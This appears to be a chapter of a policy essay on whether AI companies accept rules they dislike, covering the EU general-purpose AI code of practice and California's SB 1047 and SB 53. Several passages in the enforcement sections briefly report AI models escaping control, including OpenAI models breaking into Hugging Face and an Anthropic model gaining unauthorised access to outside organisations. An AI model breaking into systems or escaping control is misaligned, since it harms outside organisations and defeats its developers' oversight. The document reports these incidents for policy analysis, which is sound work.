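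The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work, and was trying to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. Her findings don't bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private. A company or campaigner that wants to know how the committee handled an objection still has to join a national standards body, ask to take part in the work, and respect its confidentiality rules.

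## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Company engineers hold many of the seats on the committees working out the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the European Commission instead asked independent experts to write a code of practice. Companies could comment on the drafts and refuse to sign the final code, but they had no vote. Several criticised the text before they had to decide whether to sign, so their decisions are rare evidence of how AI companies respond to a rule they dislike.

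### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, called for participants on 30 July 2024. Model providers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups had until 25 August to sign up. A separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the Commission.

The AI Office then appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Lacourt, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the office looked for expertise, experience and independence, as well as regional and gender balance. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The chairs and vice-chairs had to turn everyone's comments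 into a single text.

| Version | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The working groups met to discuss the first draft in the week of 18 November, days after it came out. The European Commission says participants could comment aloud, ask the chairs questions and answer polls. It counted around 1,000 stakeholders in the process. If each had sent two pages on the first draft, the thirteen experts would have had about 2,000 pages to read in the three weeks before they published the second. They admitted in the second draft that time had been short and that they had mostly clarified the text and added detail.

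Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in every drafting round. The European Commission justified this by pointing out that the code is mainly addressed to them. When it announced the workshops, it said the AI Office would keep the discussions transparent, for instance by giving all participants the minutes.

The Commission expected a final text in April 2025, and the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May. The code came out on 10 July, three weeks before the legal duties took effect (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission published no further draft for comment in the three months after the last comment deadline.

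### Scoring the process

Leventhal's six criteria give the process a respectable but uneven score.

| Criterion | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Mixed | All participants had the same drafts and deadlines, but only providers had separate workshops |
| Freedom from bias | Fairly good | Experts from outside the companies wrote the text after an open call, but one consultancy that helped run the process was a Microsoft partner |
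| Accuracy | Fairly good | The drafters were specialists and had a great deal of evidence, but little time to read it |
| Correctability | Good at first, then weak | Participants could attack three drafts, but not the final one |
| Representation | Broad but unequal | About 1,000 stakeholders took part, with very different access to the chairs |
| Ethicality | Mixed | The Commission announced the workshops openly, but most participants could not follow the last three months |

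The low marks for consistency and representation both come from the workshops, which providers had but copyright holders did not. There is a decent argument for holding them, since providers know how their models work, and drafters who never questioned them closely would probably have written measures that nobody could carry out. But copyright holders also know things the drafters needed, such as how often AI companies ignore their requests not to copy a website.

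Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained about the standards committees, published a critical report on the code with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. The two groups argued that the workshops gave large technology companies a structural advantage, and that other participants had far less chance to discuss the text with the chairs. They also noted that the Commission had hired consultants, including Wavestone, a Microsoft partner, to help run the process.

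People who don't get the outcome they wanted tend to think the procedure was unfair, so their complaints are usually weak evidence that it was. The complaint about access is stronger than most because the Commission's own announcements confirm that the workshops existed, though the announcements don't show how much the providers gained from them.

Correctability is hard to score for a voluntary code, because a company that thinks a measure is mistaken can decline to sign, while a novelist who thinks the copyright chapter is too weak has no equivalent option. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, did have to decide whether the code was adequate, and they approved it. The Commission also plans to review the code at least every two years, which is a long interval given how fast AI changes.

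### Who signed, and what they said

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, and separately listed xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. Those five large companies were still on the list, as were Anthropic and Mistral, so the list isn't shorter because the main developers withdrew. Accexible, the first name on a Commission list saved in April, was no longer included. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

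OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July 2025 that they would sign the code, and both praised it. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. Both companies may have had private reservations, but the public record does not show that either disagreed with the code.

Google is a better candidate. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced on 30 July 2025 that the company would sign the code, but he feared that the code and the Act would slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that could delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. He also said that the final version was better for European innovation than the early drafts. Input from Google or companies like it may therefore have led Google to sign by making the code easier to comply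 with, and the company may have disliked the final version less than the first draft.

xAI announced the next day that it would sign the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were very harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were plainly overreach. Its choice allows an unusual comparison, since the three chapters came out of one process, with the same organiser and timetable. If the fairness of that process had decided the matter, xAI would probably have treated the chapters alike. The content seems to have made the difference. In the earlier arithmetic, V was about the same for each chapter while C, the cost of complying, was higher for copyright. The comparison isn't perfect, because different experts wrote the chapters and xAI may have trusted some more than others.

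### What a signature is worth

Besides reducing paperwork, signing the code gave providers advantages in enforcement. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the code. The AI Office also said that, during the first year, it would assume signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment immediately. Companies that didn't sign could expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

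"Forcing" is too strong, as Meta proved by refusing. But the benefits are large enough to make a signature very poor evidence of acceptance owed to a fair procedure. Suppose that one in five of the companies that disliked the code would accept it because of how the experts went about their work. Suppose that 95 per cent of those companies sign, and that 80 per cent of the other critics also sign, for the benefits. The chance that a critic who signs is one of the first group is

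(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23 per cent.

The signature raises the estimate from 20 to 23 per cent. With the same invented figures, a refusal would lower it to about 6 per cent, so refusing is much more informative than signing.

Signatories also have a continuing say through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Swedish parents accepted a school closure more readily when they could influence how it happened, and the taskforce could likewise make Google more willing to accept the code. Membership could also give a company one more reason to sign a code it doesn't respect.

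OpenAI and Anthropic fail the first part of the three-part test because neither publicly said the code was wrong. Google passes the first part and, as far as anyone outside can tell, the second. There is no good evidence on the third part, which is whether Google would have refused the same text if it had come from an unfair process. In his statement, Walker credited the process with improving the text, but he did not suggest that Google would have accepted a worse one out of respect for the experts.

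### What Meta objected to

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the code as it then stood. He confirmed the refusal on 18 July, a week after the final text came out. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to delay the Act.

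Kaplan's objection about uncertainty concerned the code's content, and his other objection concerned the drafters' mandate. He did not complain that they had refused to hear Meta, which was eligible for the same workshops as its rivals. The Act provides for codes that help to apply its provisions, but it gives nobody the power to add new provisions. If the thirteen appointed experts did add duties, even a very fair hearing would not have given them the right to do so.

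The complaint about uncertainty has some substance. Under the code, providers must divide four kinds of responsibility for severe risks among their staff and managers: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses the usual methods of legal interpretation to interpret this commitment and offers a checklist. It came out in October 2026, fifteen months after companies had to decide whether to sign. But a company that refuses to sign has to rely on the Act itself, which is vaguer than the code. Uncertainty is therefore an odd reason to refuse, unless Meta feared that the code's details would hold it to more than the law did.

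Meta's conduct in the United States suggests that the mandate was not its main objection, though it was the most principled. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not submitted its models for federal review, despite pressure from the Trump administration. No European experts were involved in that review, so Meta may simply dislike outsiders examining its models. But Meta signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which let each company set its own thresholds for dangerous risk. This pattern best fits an objection to content, because Meta accepted commitments that left it a lot of discretion and refused arrangements that gave officials more control.

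When Meta refused to sign, it was also the best-known American company releasing the weights of its main models. A company can't easily monitor or withdraw a model that others have downloaded, so some safety measures would have been harder for Meta to carry out. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also publishes weights and signed the full code.

Kaplan gave his reasons openly, and Meta can reject the code and still accept the Act behind it.

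### People who had a say and lost

Many copyright holders worked hard on the code but rejected it. In March 2025 a coalition of their organisations said that no code would be better than the third draft. On 30 July, the day Google said it would sign, about 40 groups representing authors, publishers, musicians, film-makers and others issued a joint statement on the final code and the Act's related measures. They wrote that they had taken part in detail and in good faith, but that the drafters had largely ignored them, to the benefit of AI companies.

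Google and xAI thought the same copyright chapter was too strict. Complaints from both sides don't show that the chapter was balanced, since a badly made chapter can also annoy everyone. The chairs' reasons for rejecting particular proposals would be better evidence. Folger's frustration effect may also have contributed to the complaints, since these groups had put months into the process and could compare each draft with the last.

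Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the drafting in March 2025 because, it said, the third draft did not protect access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the same draft because it had moved some risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, onto an optional list. Like Meta, they said that the experts had departed from the law, but they thought the code required too little rather than too much. They were better placed than Meta to know what the Act was meant to do.

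The code requires nothing of musicians or press-freedom groups, so the only evidence of whether they accept it is how they oppose it. They seem to have kept to agreed channels. They have published statements and lobbied members of parliament, and they can still sue over copyright.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, had also taken part. In July 2025 it complained that companies had got the text weakened late in the process. In November 2026 it joined two other groups in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The groups ask for full enforcement of the Act and the code, including fines and removing models from the market. Such a request from a critic of the process looks more like acceptance than anything the companies have done. But a group that thinks a rule is too weak loses nothing when others have to follow it,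 and would presumably want it enforced however bad the drafting process had been.

### After the fines became possible

Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models, restrict them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million, far more than California can seek for a violation of SB 53. S in the earlier arithmetic rose sharply on 2 August, so a company's good behaviour after that date is weaker evidence that it respects the process than the same behaviour a year earlier.

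The threat also depends on whether the Commission can detect violations. The unit that evaluates models is small next to the companies it has to check. It has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before the powers took effect, reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Such a document is welcome from a signatory, but its timing is at least as consistent with OpenAI wanting to be ready for inspection as with OpenAI accepting the code.

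The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative. He says the office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. That nearly makes the code the standard for companies that refused to sign it, which is roughly what Meta had feared.

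Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that some providers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

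More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal requests. Only 21 companies are listed as full signatories, so at least ten of the recipients had not signed the whole code. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether signatories had published their summaries more often than the rest, which would be the most useful comparison available.

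OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have had the most public attention from the AI Office, both signed the code in full. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of its incident under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

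In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. It had not yet found that either company had broken the Act or the code.

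A model's escape doesn't prove a breach, since a company can follow its safety procedures and still lose control of a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that OpenAI's models were still in internal tests, while the Act mainly governs models on the European market. OpenAI could argue in court that the Act doesn't cover the incidents and still accept the Act. It would be harder to believe that OpenAI accepted the rules if it had promised in the code to manage risks during development and then denied that the promise covered those risks.

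Weak commitments make all of this harder to judge. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers still set some of the criteria for their own compliance, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing. A similar complaint in the November open letter is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A signatory could therefore formally comply with the code through a framework that hardly restrains it, an evasion SB 53 also allows.

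Meta has revealed little about how it meets the Act without the code. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Publishing them would excuse a genuinely open model from some of the documentation owed to the AI Office, but the exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) explained about an earlier model in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, publishing the weights would probably not spare Meta the heavier duties, and it will have to satisfy the AI Office without relying on the code.

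## American frontier-AI laws and the dispute over who may decide

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier AI a year apart, and many companies reacted to both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed the second, SB 53. Developers received SB 53 better than SB 1047, as we would expect if the consultation had made them readier to accept a law, but SB 53 also required much less of them.

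### SB 1047: opponents who had a hearing

SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. A California State Assembly analysis lists the main duties it placed on developers. Before training a model, a developer needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to hire outside auditors.

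The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill. According to LAist, Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable for the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill. Its newsletter, CalChamber Alert, promoted a study that predicted large parts of California's AI industry would close or leave (*AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, 2024).

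Legislators listened to companies. Anthropic (2024) had asked for amendments, and told Newsom that the revised bill was about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. Legislators had dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but kept other provisions Anthropic disliked, such as short deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain.

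OpenAI's reaction better illustrates the limits of consultation. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) thanked him for his staff's engagement over several months and supported the bill's focus on safety, but opposed the bill because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was exaggerating slightly, since the letter objected to giving state agencies responsibility for national-security risks. But OpenAI's main objection was to who would decide, and California could not have resolved that by consulting the company better.

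Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill for other reasons. He thought regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. He rejected the idea that California had no role, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

### The expert group

Newsom's advisers were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments through an online form and finished it in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessment, but took no position on any bill.

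The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described public participation in this as robust. The group received just over 60 submissions, compared with almost 430 in the first consultation on the European code. The submissions were fairly balanced, with academia, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter of them. At least one earlier opponent of SB 1047, the AI Alliance, took part by submitting *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

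Bommasani and colleagues also published a summary of the criticisms, including many they disagreed with. For example, some respondents thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The summary let respondents check whether the group had understood their objections, which the public cannot do after a private meeting.

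Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study by Ziosi and others. A rival that already distrusted the process might give the group's advice less weight because of this, although the later job doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2025.

### What the legislature did with the advice

In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened SB 53 to follow the report more closely, adding yearly outside audits starting in 2030. By August the bill included penalties of up to $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025).

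Legislators removed much of this in early September "to address opposition concerns", according to the California State Assembly analysis. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July draft covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

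| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped before the final vote |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
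| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for changes, then welcomed the law |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it "a positive step" |
| Google | Critical | Took no public position |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

Under SB 1047, a repeat offence involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train could have brought a $300 million penalty, 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. But SB 1047's penalty would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk, while SB 53 can penalize a company for failing to publish a document.

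The appropriations committee estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, including about $2 million a year for eight people at its Department of Justice, but not what it would cost companies. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, which suggests that the cost to the leading developers would be low.

Legislators made the final changes to SB 53 much less openly than the expert group had done its work. According to the San Francisco Public Press, an Assembly committee decides in secret which of hundreds of bills will go forward. The committee released SB 53 on 29 August with one amendment that weakened it, and legislators made dozens more changes by 5 September. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts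 and academics. Asked who had wanted which edits, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

### Consultation or concessions?

The order of events helps to separate the two explanations. In July, a month after the experts reported, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless legislators amended it. The September analysis listed all of them with the same positions. The consultation had therefore not changed these groups' positions, and apparently the concessions had not either, although the analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

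The report did change how opponents argued. The chamber and two technology trade associations quoted it against the bill, because Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. A small company can build a dangerous model, but SB 53's revenue threshold spares it the heaviest duties. The experts had given opponents a stronger argument. That may be good for the debate, since both sides were now appealing to the same document, but it is not the same as opponents accepting the bill.

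Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 in September, after the main concessions. In its letter, the company credited the expert group's approach and contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It seems to have valued both the experts' advice and the lighter burden.

News reports disagree about OpenAI's position before the bill became law. GovTech calls OpenAI and Meta among the most vocal opponents, while Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites a Politico report that neither had publicly opposed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom asking that companies following federal or international frameworks count as complying with state rules. The final text partly met this request by allowing California's Office of Emergency Services to accept equivalent federal rules in place of the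 state's. OpenAI told reporters it was pleased with the "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025), which was close to what it had requested.

Public praise may also conceal opposition, because a company can leave its trade association to object. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reports that trade groups whose members include some of these companies urged Newsom to veto the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz criticized the law openly. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, found some of the provisions for start-ups thoughtful, but said the law was wrong to regulate how companies develop the technology.

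In the earlier arithmetic, C, the cost of following the law, fell sharply between the two bills, while V, the weight developers gave to the process, may have risen. Suppose following SB 1047 would have cost a developer 10, following SB 53 costs it 2, and the consequences of refusing either are worth 3. The developer would then follow SB 53 even if V were zero. Developers' responses would tell us about V only if California had passed something close to SB 1047 after the same consultation that preceded SB 53.

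Critics thought the legislature had conceded too much. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that without audits the law was more "trust" than "verify", because the state would rarely learn of a broken promise unless an insider spoke up. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the maximum penalty for an incident that killed 50 people came to $20,000 per death.

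The bill's sponsors also lost the audit requirement, yet one of them, the youth-led group Encode, called the law a notable win. Encode's response looks a little like losers' consent, though the sponsors may simply have been pleased with the result, since they had ended 2024 with no law.

### Frameworks, and an alleged breach

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance framework the month before, and other large developers published theirs around the same time. Most already had safety policies, so publishing the frameworks shows little about their attitude to the law.

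The next month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

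The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI may have sincerely read its text that way. But a company that benefits from ambiguity in its own rules has an incentive to write them unclearly. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and California could treat safety frameworks similarly. OpenAI could also show good faith by rewriting the sentence so that it could not use the same defence again.

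### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

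The July 2025 draft might have covered the break-in, unlike the final law. Under the draft, a loss of control over a model was reportable if it harmed someone's finances or property rights. Legislators later limited the clause to death and bodily injury. OpenAI was asking California to close a gap that concessions to the bill's opponents had probably helped create.

The break-in still looks like a better explanation than procedure. California held no new consultation on SB 53 that could have won OpenAI over, and the company's definition of a serious incident closely fits what had just happened. It would not cover, for instance, a model that offered a tester help with a pathogen. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the request, since it was already paying for new monitoring and a law would make its rivals pay as well.

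The incident can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had begun to work with state legislators on other bills. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in a law that Newsom signed in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, age checks and parental controls, and makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output.

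OpenAI's staff negotiated, sometimes heatedly, with the people who wrote the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI then said it was happy to support the result. The process was closer to American negotiated rulemaking than to an ordinary hearing, though without the published list of members and topics. Forlini's source could not say which points had been most contentious, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI agreed to anything it still thinks wrong or was simply satisfied with the terms.

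A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that state laws would cause confusion and burden companies, and had welcomed the aim of a single national approach. As states kept passing laws, OpenAI may have concluded that helping to write them was the better strategy.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's legislature first approved a tougher bill, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. The San Francisco Public Press wrote in 2025 that New York might have withstood the industry's lobbying better. But by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and legislators had agreed to cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, while keeping the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect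 in January 2027.

A developer that has already written a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois. Complying there will take little extra work, so it will be little evidence of what the developer thinks of how those states made their rules. New York's shorter reporting deadline is the exception. If a company dislikes the deadline but still sends a full report on the third day, when a vague one might pass, that would be better evidence of acceptance.

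### When the objection is to the rule-maker

OpenAI's 2024 letter was part of a wider dispute over whether states should regulate frontier AI at all. McCune told GovTech that the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states to take the lead, which could leave start-ups facing 50 different sets of rules. More hearings in California would not have met that objection, because he thought the state should leave regulation to the federal government.

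People who agree about who should decide can still disagree about a particular law. Anthropic also thinks that frontier AI safety is ideally a federal matter, but it supported SB 53 because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI opposed SB 1047 by arguing that regulation should be federal, but two years later it asked California for a stronger law, so its objection to state authority was evidently not absolute. One way to test such an objection is to check whether the company also raises it against rules it likes.

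California's legislators have also been selective about preemption. SB 53 prevents cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, even though the state did not want Congress to override state rules.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to get the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and in November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53. They hoped that the state's experience would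 inform federal policy.

A company can ask Congress to override a state's law and still accept that law in the meantime. American federalism provides for such disputes, and the company can publish its framework while it lobbies. It can also accept a law while challenging it in court. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different statute, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak. A company that sues still treats the law as binding if it complies while the case proceeds or gets a court's permission to wait. If it publishes a meaningless summary, it is using the lawsuit as an excuse not to comply.

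Election spending is harder to judge. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws. In November 2025 the fund named its first target, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's bill who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own fund and soon afterwards called SB 53 a positive step.

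Such spending is legal, and voting out the people who made a rule is one of the most accepted ways to change it in a democracy. But the spending can damage the next procedure, because a legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may give way to a developer before the hearing starts. Safety groups and ordinary residents would then have good reason to think the hearing unfair. Christiano argues that a vote binds the losers because it treats them as equals. That argument is weaker when a few donors can frighten the legislators who vote.

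Critics who think the laws are far too weak have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits want to stop further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

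Waldron would probably dislike this lawsuit, since the nonprofits are asking a judge for something much stricter than elected legislators chose in SB 53. But the legislature also wrote the laws the nonprofits rely on, and suing is closer to acceptance than blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The case was only three weeks old in early December. If the nonprofits lose, their choice between appealing, campaigning and obstructing will better show whether they accept the process.

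### Opposition that nobody sees

These challenges are public, but companies can also evade a law quietly. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "null compliance", which happened under an earlier AI rule in New York. Companies could decide for themselves whether the rule covered them, and most behaved as if it didn't. SB 53 has a similar weakness. A developer knows far better than the state how much computing power went into a model, so the developer could quietly conclude that the model fell just under the threshold.

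Some evidence should come from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must start doing the same for whistleblowers' reports. The summaries will be anonymous, so they won't show which companies reported faithfully. But if whistleblowers describe many serious incidents and developers have reported almost none, the published frameworks will be much weaker evidence of acceptance.
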